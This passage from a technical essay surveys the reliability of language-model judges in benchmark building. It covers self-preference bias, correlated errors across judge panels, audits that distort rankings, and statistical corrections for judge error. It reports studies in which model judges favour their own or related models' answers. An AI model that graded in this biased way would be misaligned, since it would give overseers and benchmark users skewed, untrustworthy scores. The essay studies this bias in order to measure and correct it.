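Eight of the 20 models favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses, and three showed no clear preference. Better models were not reliably fairer, and the preference varied between versions from one company. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored +22.6 points. Seven models, none of them in the table, chose the better response less than 80% of the time even when the quality scores were at least 2.5 points apart, so they were too inaccurate for their preferences to mean much.

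These figures depend on whether the paired responses were equal, which was not determined with an answer key. The two scoring models' scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the maximum difference allowed for calling two responses equal. In a check on difficult cases, human groupings matched the automatic ones on 79.8% of pairs.

The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues suggest. They intend it to cancel out general preferences for length or style. But by their definition, each pair of other models' responses counts twice, with each response as the target once, so a judge can choose the target at most half the time on average, whatever style it likes. The baseline therefore corrects for judges whose choice changes with the order of the responses, but not for a model that writes in a way most judges like. Giving the same pairs to other judges would show whether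 they favoured LongCat's responses too.

Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by asking the judge for separate choices on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased models. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025), which compares judges' verdicts with those of three other models, finds that the style of the responses and the judge's later training data both affect self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) attributes self-preference partly to the fact that a model assigns high probability to its own writing, and models tend to score probable text higher.

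The article also describes preference leakage. Developers often train models on text written by stronger models. If the stronger model later acts as a judge, it may favour the style that the trained model learned from it. The same can happen if the judge is derived from the stronger model or otherwise related to it. Outsiders can rarely check for this, because most developers do not publish their training sources.

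A student model could also learn its teacher's mistakes. To separate this effect from a judge's preference for answers like its own, a researcher could train two copies of a model on correct solutions from different teachers, then have each teacher judge both students. The researcher could compare how often each teacher marks the same wrong answer correct when its own student wrote it and when the other student did.

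### What changes when the judge has a key

Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of self-preference when their judges compared answers with a key. They tested only a few judges, but there is good reason to expect this result. If the key is 6 kWh and the response is 21.6 MJ, the judge only has to check whether the two amounts are equal, and the response contains little of the model's writing for it to favour. Even if the judge would have made the same mistake as the model, the wrong answer still wouldn't match the key.

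A judge with an answer key can still favour related models in borderline cases. Suppose that 5 of every 100 responses are hard to compare with the key, and the judge passes 70% of these when a related model wrote them and 40% otherwise. The related model's score rises by only 1.5 points. Without a key, the judge could pass any wrong answer that looks right to it, so a model with 40 wrong answers could gain much more. A judge also relies on its own answer when it overrules the key, as many judges did in the experiments by Lee and colleagues.

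Favouring answers like its own becomes a problem again when the judge audits the answer key, because it can no longer treat the key as correct. Style may matter little if the key is only a number or a few words, but it could matter if the judge also sees a worked solution. Shared mistakes matter in either case, and their effect depends on who wrote the key.

A judge that favours its own wrong answer over a correct key written by a person will remove a sound item. If a model wrote the key, a related judge may approve the model's mistakes. Suppose 100 of the model's 1,000 answers are wrong. An unrelated judge that would make 20 of the same mistakes will probably miss those 20 errors, while a related judge that would make 60 of them could miss three times as many. Removing the model's name from the prompt would not help, because the related judge would still accept the same wrong answers.

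### Whether a panel of judges helps

The usual remedy is to use several judges from different companies. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of the faulty items in an audit. If their errors are independent, all three will miss a given faulty item 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If they always miss the same items, all three will miss 20%, and the second and third judges will catch nothing that the first missed.

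In real panels, judges' errors are partly correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven companies. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people served as the key. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the two judges always fail on the same items.

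The table applies a correlation of 0.39 to the three-judge audit and adds the assumption that each judge wrongly removes 10% of sound items. The middle column comes from a simple model in which the judges give identical verdicts 39% of the time and independent ones otherwise:

| Removal rule and type of error | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any judge objects: missed errors | 0.8% | 8.3% | 20% |
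| Any judge objects: wrongful discards | 27.1% | 20.4% | 10% |
| Two judges object: missed errors | 10.4% | 14.1% | 20% |
| Two judges object: wrongful discards | 2.8% | 5.6% | 10% |

At this correlation, a panel that removes an item whenever any judge objects misses about ten times as many errors as it would if the judges were independent. It still misses fewer errors than a single judge, but removes twice as many sound items. A panel that requires two objections misses fewer errors and removes fewer sound items than a single judge, though the improvement is smaller than it would be with independent judges.

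Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is their average error correlation. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. However many judges a builder added at that correlation, the total could never exceed about 2.6. Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best judge | Effective votes |
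|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |

The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, because a builder who has no known answers can't tell which judge is best. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random would be on average.

When all nine judges gave the same answer on MNLI, it matched the human majority 90.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The human majority may be debatable on some of these items, since Kohli deliberately included many that had divided people. The judges' errors might be less correlated on exam questions with one clear answer.

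Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In the MMLU data, Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They know of no public link between the two. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, 130 in all, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Newer and stronger judges may therefore make a panel more accurate without making it more independent.

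Judges can also share errors for reasons outside the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of automated judge made correlated errors, even when the researchers used each vendor's more advanced models. Possible causes include similar training, overly literal reading and conventions missing from the instructions. If the instructions are at fault, adding judges with the same prompt will repeat the problem.

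The better vote-counting methods tested on Kohli's panel closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. Weaver's weighted votes helped much more, but on a different task, choosing among 100 answers.

A panel should therefore be small and made up of judges that fail on different items with known answers. In Kohli's test, going from five judges to nine added only 0.22 effective votes. Giving the judges different evidence may help more. On the nitrogen item, three models working from memory could all leave out the surroundings, but a model that looked up a worked example of the total entropy change would have a separate chance to include them.

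## How a judge's errors shape the benchmark

In an audit, the judge decides which items stay in the benchmark, and the builders then use those items to score models, some of which resemble the judge. If the judge removes sound items that it can't solve and keeps faulty ones whose keys repeat its own mistakes, the benchmark will favour models with the same strengths and weaknesses. This can happen even if the judge doesn't prefer its own answers, although self-preference in grading can add to the effect. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports self-preference about as large as the gap between two leading models' scores.

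### Sound items that the judge cannot solve

Suppose a benchmark has 600 sound but hard items, and the judge can solve half of them. It keeps 90% of the items it can solve but only 50% of the rest, because it often rejects a correct key that differs from its own answer. That leaves 420 items, of which the judge can solve 270. The filtering alone has raised the share it can solve from 50% to 64%.

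The effect on other models depends on how many of their correct answers are to questions the judge can also solve:

| Model | Solves before the audit | Of these, the judge also solves | Solves after the audit | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 300 | 300 | 270 | 50% | 64% |
| A similar model | 300 | 240 | 246 | 50% | 59% |
| An unrelated model | 300 | 150 | 210 | 50% | 50% |
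| A stronger model | 360 | 210 | 264 | 60% | 63% |

The first three models were tied before the audit. Afterwards, the judge was 14 points ahead of the unrelated model and also ahead of the stronger model.

If s is the share of sound items that the judge can solve, k the share of those that it keeps, and u the share of the others that it keeps, then

judge's score after the audit = sk / (sk + (1 − s)u)

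If k and u are equal, the score stays at s however many items the judge removes, so the distortion comes from the difference between the two rates.

The judge's lead is also smaller if it checks only part of the benchmark. Suppose the 600 items come from a benchmark of 6,000, and the judge and the unrelated model each solve 80% of the other 5,400. The audit would then put the judge only about 1 point ahead on the full benchmark.

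Some evidence suggests that judges reject correct answers because of mistakes in their own. Zhou and colleagues examined cases in which a judge had rejected a correct answer. In their "hard" group of problems, the judge's own answer contained a mistake in 39.1% of these cases. They used another model to find the mistakes, so the figure is approximate.

Some builders keep only the problems a model can solve. In the 600-item example, a judge that kept only the items it could solve would score 100% on those items. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) kept an easy or medium problem only if GPT-5 solved it on the first attempt, and a hard one only if GPT-5 solved it at least once in three attempts. The researchers used the problems to train smaller models, and they acknowledge that the filtering would probably favour GPT-5's family if the problems were used as a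 benchmark.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a less strict filter for training questions. The developers dropped a question if a model that saw the stored answer judged it invalid or preferred a common alternative. When the model prefers an alternative that is a common mistake, this filter discards a sound question.

### Faulty keys that match the judge's mistakes

Suppose that 50 of a benchmark's keys are wrong, and that 20 of them match the judge's own wrong answers. The judge removes only the other 30. The benchmark now has fewer errors, but each of the remaining 20 gives the judge an undeserved point. An unrelated model that matched 10 of the removed keys loses 10 undeserved points, while the judge loses none.

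In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model gains from an answer key that contains the model's own mistakes. They had seven models write benchmarks and then take them. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. A result of 1.10 means a model scored 10% above the reference average.

The models' relative scores in mathematics were 0.103 higher on average on benchmarks they had written themselves than on a benchmark written by people. When each model wrote only the answer key for the human-written questions, its relative score rose by 0.092. For language understanding, the increases were 0.058 when the models wrote both the questions and the key, and 0.055 when they wrote only the key. The models' writing style and choice of topics had much smaller effects.

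This is an extreme case because the model wrote every key. A judge that audits human-written keys can only preserve errors that people made, and it may make few of the same errors itself. The risk is greater when the same family of models writes and checks the answers.

### Faulty keys that the judge never sees

A judge that examines only the items every model failed, as in *DatBench*, will miss any faulty key that at least one model matched. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) provides data on how many errors this leaves, using 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset of images sorted into 1,000 classes. People have since relabelled all 50,000, so researchers can check the original labels against the new ones.

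All 66 image classifiers in the main test failed on 1,892 of the photographs. Of those with a clear new label, 61% had originally been mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Unanimous failure is therefore a good sign of a faulty label. But these figures imply that the 1,892 photographs contain only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. For each of the other wrong labels, at least one classifier gave the same wrong answer.

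The share could differ for language models. The 66 classifiers learned from ImageNet's training labels and may have picked up the labellers' habits, which would make them more likely to match a wrong label.

A single unusual model can hide many label errors from the judge. Land tested 114 models on benchmarks that included preference benchmarks, where a model chooses the best of several responses. One reward model agreed with 78% of the preference labels that the analysis had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for other reward models. It may have been trained on the benchmark data. If a builder included this model in the screening group and had the judge check only the labels that every model disagreed with, the judge would never check that 78%.

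The screening model can also be one of the models being ranked. When Ansari and colleagues audited the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, they sent experts only the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The experts removed 86 of them. Nobody examined the other 104 questions in the set. Before the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 all scored about 47%. On the remaining 116 questions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 78.7%, Claude Fable 5 scored 75.7% and Kimi K3 scored 72.8%.

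The choice of questions for expert review could have contributed to GPT-5.6-Sol's lead. The experts would probably have removed a question if only Kimi K3 matched its faulty key, but they would not have looked at it if only GPT-5.6-Sol did. The lead could also reflect a real difference that the faulty questions had hidden, or chance, since 3 points is three or four questions. An expert review of a sample of the 104 unexamined questions would help settle this.

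Builders can reduce the problem by examining more than unanimous failures. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning, researchers manually reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys. Land looks for items on which stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to match the key. GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys, but it did so after considering other strong models' judgements, so a mistake that the strong models shared would count as a successful detection.

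### Rankings before and after model-based filtering

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, compared rankings before and after models had filtered the questions. They used model judges to check up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules of good question writing, then removed those that broke two or more. As a control, they also ranked the models on random subsets of the same size. These are the ranks of the top four of the ten models:

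| Model | All questions | Random subsets | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The filtering changed the ranking more than random removal did. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to the writing errors, which is plausible because badly written questions can mislead some models more than others. But all ten ranked models were also candidate judges. For each rule, the researchers chose the candidate that agreed best with people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall agreement on writing errors. Gemini may have gained because it helped choose the questions.

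The random subsets cannot rule this out, since no model chose them. Repeating the filtering with judges from outside the ranking would be a better test. In any case, Gemini was only 0.3 points ahead of GPT-5 at the top of the ranking after filtering.

*DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, tests a change of filter. One model, gpt-oss-120b, had written the questions and removed the easy ones. When a weaker Llama model did the filtering instead, it kept 78.8% of the questions that gpt-oss-120b had kept. The paper concludes that the choice of filter mainly sets the difficulty. But about a fifth of the questions gpt-oss-120b kept depended on that choice, and similar difficulty does not guarantee the same ranking.

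Filtering can also lower the scores of the models used for it. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark on architecture, four models answered 2,200 candidate questions. The builders selected the 1,013 that at most two models had answered correctly, then reviewed them by hand. The four models averaged only 36% on this selection. An equally good model that had not taken part would probably do better, because its errors did not affect which questions were selected.

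The effects can add up when one model writes the test and grades the responses. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts into English, and each model graded the translations of the texts it had written. Averaged over four languages, each model ranked itself first.

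An independent program also graded the translations, to separate the effects. Under its grading, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts. When the models also did the grading, their advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. This experiment had no answer key to limit self-preference.

### When the benefits outweigh the bias

Leaving a faulty key in place also distorts scores. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the items in a 498-item part of BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns a question into a database query. They then corrected a separate sample of 100 BIRD items and retested 16 systems. Systems moved by up to nine places in the ranking, and CHESS rose from seventh to first as its score went from 62% to 81%. Small rank changes on 100 items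 could be chance, but a 19-point gain is hard to attribute to chance.

Errors in an answer key don't always have this effect. For *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on how fast programs run, researchers corrupted about 15% of the labels and saw few changes in the ranking. Every model is graded against the same wrong labels, so their scores fall together. This reasoning applies to random errors that no model is especially likely to match, but not to errors that survive a model's audit because they match its own mistakes.

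Filtering is therefore most justified when many keys are wrong and the judge can recognise most of the wrong ones. Guo's results support starting with unanimous failures, since removing all of those photographs without a judge would have been right 61% of the time. A judge is worth using there only if its verdicts are more accurate than that.

Joshi and colleagues also argue that they had more items than they needed for *DatBench*, so losing some valid ones was acceptable. This is true for the precision of the scores. In the 600-item example, the standard error of a score of 50% rises only from about 2.0 points before the audit to about 2.4 after it. But a surplus does not correct the judge's 14-point gain, because a larger benchmark filtered the same way would have the same bias. The argument holds if the judge discards sound items at about the same rate whether or not it can solve them,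 and if enough hard items remain in each subject.

Another defence is that a judge outside the ranking, such as GPT-5.2 in *DatBench*, can't raise its own score. Similar models can still benefit, like the one in the example that rose from 50% to 59%. Xu and colleagues found that leading models could still rank much weaker ones reliably when the differences in quality were large. That is reassuring when the benchmark compares small models of clearly different ability, but less so when people later use it to compare newer models from the judge's own family with close competitors.

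### Safeguards and what they catch

If the judge solves each item before it sees the key, the builder can compare how often it removes items it solved with how often it removes items it didn't. In the 600-item example, it removes 10% of the items it solved and 50% of the others, a clear warning that it may be removing items because it got them wrong. The builder can then send the unsolved items to someone else instead of accepting the judge's verdict. Solving items first won't catch a wrong key that matches the judge's own wrong answer.

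**Planted items** can reveal those mistakes. The builder mixes in items that experts have confirmed as sound and items with keys known to be wrong, without telling the judge which are which. The faulty keys should include wrong answers that models have actually given, since obvious errors would make the judge look too good. The sound items should include some that the judge can't solve. The judge in the example would wrongly remove about 10 of 100 sound items that it can solve and about 50 of 100 that it can't.

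Guo tested a human annotator with planted images whose labels were known to be right or wrong. The annotator missed 4 of the 14 wrong labels and did not flag any correct ones. Correcting for these misses raised the estimated share of wrong labels in one group of images from 41% to 57%, but with so few planted errors, the plausible range was 40% to 90%.

Planted items also need to resemble the rest of the benchmark. In Guo's study, an image counted as mislabelled only if two model judges agreed that it was. The judges found 68% of the wrong labels among ImageNet photographs on which classifiers had failed. On a sample from ImageNet-A, a separate set of difficult photographs, they found only 1 of the 14 wrong labels that the annotator had identified.

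**Sending disagreements to experts** catches sound items that the judge wrongly flagged. Jin and Zhu used a model that could query the database before reporting a fault, and SQL experts then checked its reports. The experts confirmed 83% of the reports on BIRD and 89% on a second benchmark. Without this check, the builders would have removed or changed a sound item for roughly one in six reports on BIRD and one in nine on the other benchmark.

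Tools such as databases, code and search give the judge evidence beyond its memory. In one BIRD item, the question is about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the answer key uses a column that also counts kindergarten pupils. A judge that can inspect the data is more likely to notice the mismatch. Tools do not help if the judge checks the wrong thing, as it might on the nitrogen item.

Builders with few experts can first check problems with several models that they don't plan to rank. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) recommends keeping a problem if at least two such models match the key and the others don't agree on a different answer. The builder discards the problem if most of the models agree on a different answer, and has a person examine it if the models each give a different wrong answer. Having a person examine both groups of problems would be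 safer, because the models may share a mistake.

Models can also influence the experts who settle their disagreements with the key, as may have happened in the audit of Humanity's Last Exam. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which is about choosing the right meaning of a word in context, models helped select labels for review and highlighted possible answers, but people made the final decisions. On the 211 items whose labels changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 points and lost 5. This is good evidence that it had not simply memorised the old labels, but weaker evidence that the new labels are right, since the highlighted answers may have influenced the reviewers.

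If the builders repair items, they should also check the new versions. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to fix writing errors in questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new error.

Publishing the removed items, with the judge's answers and reasons, lets other people find wrongly removed items that the benchmark's builders missed. They can also test whether a different judge would have removed the same items.

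Reporting scores on both versions shows whether the audit changed the ranking. Separate scores on the removed items also help. In the 600-item example, the judge solves only 17% of the 180 removed items, while the unrelated model solves 50%. A difference like this doesn't prove that the judge was wrong, since the unrelated model might have matched faulty keys, but the builder can use it to decide which items to send to an expert. Random subsets of the same size, like those Balepur and colleagues used, show how much the ranking would change by chance.

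When the audit corrects keys instead of removing items, measured accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. Guo rescored models on the part of the ImageNet-Hard benchmark that comes from ImageNet. When the corrected labels counted as right as well as the original ones, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When only the corrected labels counted, its accuracy on the images that had one rose from 64.3% to just 65.3%. Under this second rule, the model gained points for correct answers previously marked wrong, but lost almost as many that it had received for matching wrong labels.

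## Measuring the judge and correcting for its errors

Before trusting a judge, a builder needs to know how often it is wrong. The builder can measure this with planted items that have known answers, or by having people label a sample of the judge's real cases and comparing their labels with its verdicts. The builder can then use those labels to correct a benchmark score for the judge's errors.

### Building a labelled sample

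The annotators must answer the same question as the judge. To test a grader, they label whether each response matches the key, even if they think the key is wrong. To test an auditor, they label whether the item itself is sound. A judge that accurately matches responses to the key can still be poor at finding flawed items.

Annotators should also record their reasons. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* gives an example in which a model wrote the motto "Experiencing the prehistoric era" for a children's brand. A human annotator labeled it "fail" because it is too formal for children and lacks the loud, fun tone the brand wanted. If a judge passes the motto, the builder can use that reason to work out whether the judge missed something or its instructions were incomplete.

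Annotators should label each response without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model that wrote it. An annotator who has just read the judge's confident explanation of why a key is wrong may be inclined to agree, which would make the judge seem more accurate than it is.

Two people should label each case independently, and a third should settle their disagreements. With a single annotator, that person's mistakes look like errors by the judge. If the annotator is wrong on 3% of cases, even a perfect judge will seem only 97% accurate.

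A simple random sample may contain too few of the cases that matter. If a judge passes 95% of responses, a random sample of 200 will include only about 10 that it failed. It is better to sample passed and failed responses separately, then scale the results up to the full set. Suppose a judge grades 10,000 responses and people label 200 from each group:

| Judge's verdict | Responses | Labelled | Wrong verdicts in the sample | Estimated wrong verdicts in total |
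|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 7,000 | 200 | 10 | 350 |
| Fail | 3,000 | 200 | 40 | 600 |

An estimated 7,250 responses are correct, of which the judge passed 6,650 and failed 600. The false reject rate is therefore 600 / 7,250, or 8.3%, and the false accept rate is 350 / 2,750, or 12.7%. Calculating directly from the 400 labelled responses would give a false reject rate of 17.4% and a false accept rate of 5.9%, because responses the judge failed make up half of the sample but only 30% of the full set.

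### A judge tested on 52 cases

In *D3-Gym*, Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026) built a collection of scientific data-analysis tasks from published research code. They ran 1,263 reference solutions and had GPT-5.2, the model that audited *DatBench*, check the output files. The judge saw the task, the output files and excerpts from the data, and decided whether every requested file was there and its contents were plausible. It passed the outputs of 565 solutions, which became the reference results for the final tasks. The judge had no trusted answers to compare the outputs with, so its job was closer to auditing an answer key than to grading.

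To test the judge, one of the researchers independently labelled 52 outputs. The judge agreed on 48 of them, with a kappa of 0.85, a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.87. All four disagreements were false rejects. These figures imply the following counts, although 26 correct accepts and 22 correct rejects would fit the rounded figures equally well:

| | Researcher: acceptable | Researcher: not acceptable |
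|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 27 | 0 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 21 |

The false reject rate is 4 / 31, or 13%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 30%. The judge accepted none of the 21 bad outputs in the sample, but its true false accept rate could still be above zero. If that rate is f, the chance of seeing no false accepts is (1 − f)²¹. This chance is 5% when f is about 13%, so 13% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. A quick approximation of the bound for zero errors in n cases is 3 / n, which gives 14% here. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 bad outputs with no false accepts.

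Moussa and colleagues conclude that the judge may discard some valid tasks but does not let low-quality outputs into the dataset. Their sample is too small to establish that no low-quality outputs get in. Even if about 10% of accepted outputs were bad, a sample of 27 could contain none, and at that rate nearly 60 of the 565 tasks would be bad. One researcher assigned all the labels, so some of the four false rejects could be labeling mistakes.

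*D3-Gym* also shows that raw agreement can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a program for each task to grade new solutions. For 50 tasks, doctoral students spent 175 hours writing and checking trusted grading programs, and the researchers ran both sets of programs on 424 solutions. Claude's programs agreed with the trusted ones on 87.5% of verdicts. Programs from a simpler method failed every solution, yet they agreed with the trusted ones on 86.1%.

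The published rates imply that 59 of the 424 solutions were acceptable. Claude's programs passed 39 of these and 33 of the 365 unacceptable ones. Their false accept rate was only 9%, but 46% of the 72 solutions they passed were unacceptable. Moussa and colleagues describe the accepted solutions as reliable, which these counts do not support.

### When faulty items are rare

Key audits have a similar problem because most keys are usually right. Take a benchmark of 10,000 items in which 5% of the keys are faulty. The judge catches 80% of the faulty items but also flags 5% of the sound ones:

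| | Faulty items | Sound items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Kept | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |

More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the judge is right about 94% of the items. Removing every flagged item would reduce the share of faulty keys from 5% to 1.1%, but the benchmark would lose 475 sound items. If experts checked the 875 flagged items instead, they would find 400 faulty keys, compared with about 44 in a random sample of the same size. This judge is useful for choosing which items experts should review, but too many of its flags are wrong for it to remove items by itself.

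With the same error rates, the share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common faulty keys are:

| Share of keys that are faulty | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |

Auditing only items that many strong models fail raises this share, but the judge's error rates may be higher on those items, so the builder should measure them there.

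If 5% of the keys are faulty and 90% of the flags must be right, the judge can wrongly flag at most 44 of the 9,500 sound items, or just under 0.5%. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take more than 600 sound test items, even if the judge flagged none of them.

MagicSchool, an educational AI service, had a more extreme version of this problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes its 21 automated judges, each looking for one kind of failure in the service's responses, such as a factual error or an answer that breaks off. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were right. The redesigned judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 (49%) were right.

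The team softened many of the judges' instructions. For example, it told some judges to pass a response when the failure was debatable. It also chose a model for each judge separately. Most judges now check a response several times with the same model and flag it only if every run finds a failure. Because the team made these changes together, the results do not show how much each one helped.

Requiring every run to agree can also hide real failures. If a judge caught 80% of failures on each run and the runs were independent, all five runs would catch a given failure only 33% of the time. Repeated runs of one model usually agree more often than independent runs would.

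To check for missed failures, the team created 570 cases with obvious, severe faults, and the redesigned judges caught all of them. This is little evidence that they would catch subtler faults. The smallest set for any judge had only 12 cases, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

The 49% would probably be lower on new cases, because the team used the same test cases to choose the judges' settings. The team also used different methods to count the correct flags. People checked all of the later flags, but the team used fixed rules to dismiss some of the earlier ones and might have dismissed real failures. Even if the earlier flags had included all 43 failures found later, only 1.1% of those flags would have been correct.

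### Correcting a benchmark score

A builder who knows a judge's error rates can estimate what a model's score would have been without the errors. The formula uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of correct answers that the judge passes. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails, or 100% minus the false accept rate.

The judge passes some correct answers and some wrong ones, so

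observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 80% passes 60% of a model's answers. The model's true accuracy is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.77, or about 52%. Of 1,000 answers, about 520 are correct, and the judge passes 504 of them. It also passes 96 of the 480 wrong ones, for a total of 600.

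Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and statisticians have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model judges.

The same judge can make one model's score too high and another's too low. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate equals

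false accept rate / (false accept rate + false reject rate)

For the judge in the example, this is 0.20 / 0.23, or 87%. The judge overstates the accuracy of models whose true accuracy is below 87% and understates it for models above that. The strict judge in *Beyond Case Law* had a false accept rate of 3.2% and a false reject rate of 15%, so it would understate the score of any model with a true accuracy above about 18%.

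The correction works poorly when the judge is not much better than guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. In the example, that quantity is 0.77, so an error of 1 point in the observed rate changes the corrected score by 1.3 points. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the quantity would be 0.2 and the same error would change the score by 5 points. The corrected score can be negative if the observed rate is lower than the estimated false accept rate. A negative score suggests that the error rates do not fit the data or that the samples are too small.

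The correction also cannot fix errors in the answer key. If the annotators labelled responses by whether they matched the key, the corrected score estimates how often the model's answers actually match the key, even where the key is wrong.

In an audit, the same formula can estimate the share of keys that are faulty. In the 10,000-item example, the judge flagged 8.75% of items, caught 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones. The estimate is (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 5%, which matches the true share. If the builder had instead measured the wrong-flag rate on 200 sound items and found 10 wrong flags, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 2.4% to 9%, and the estimated share of faulty keys would range from about 8% down to zero.

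### How uncertain the corrected score is

A corrected score is uncertain because the benchmark has a limited number of questions and because the builder estimated the judge's error rates from a limited number of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues combine both sources. Apart from small-sample adjustments, their standard error is

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

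where p is the observed rate on n responses, θ is the corrected rate, q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ wrong answers, and q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ correct answers.

Suppose the 60% score came from 1,000 responses, and the builder measured the judge's error rates on 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. The 95% interval for the corrected score is then 52% plus or minus 6.7 points, or about 45% to 59%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would be narrower, at 57% to 63%, but would exclude the best estimate of 52%. Grading unlimited extra responses would reduce the margin only to 5.4 points, because the error rates would still depend on 200 labels.

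The builder can reduce the uncertainty slightly by choosing which answers to label. In this example, most of the uncertainty about the error rates comes from the specificity, so wrong answers are more useful to label. Labelling about 137 wrong and 63 correct answers, instead of 100 of each, reduces the margin from 6.7 to 6.4 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling about 10 of each first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

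**Prediction-powered inference** is another way to correct a score. The builder labels a random sample of the model's responses by hand, subtracts the human pass rate on that sample from the judge's, and then subtracts this difference from the judge's overall pass rate. If the judge passes 60% of all responses, and on the labelled sample it passes 58% while people pass 50%, the corrected score is 52%. A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

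This method depends on the labelled sample resembling the rest of the responses. Suppose the builder labels easier questions, on which the model is right 80% of the time, and the judge still has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 80%. The judge overstates the model's score by only 1.6 points on the easy questions, compared with 8 points on the full benchmark. Subtracting 1.6 points from 60% would give 58.4%, still much too high. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the correct score, 52%.

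Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen partly for this reason. But the method assumes the judge has the same error rates on both sets of questions, and Zhou and colleagues found that judges pass a larger share of correct answers on easier problems. Labelling a random sample from the actual benchmark is safer with either method.

### When the judge treats models differently

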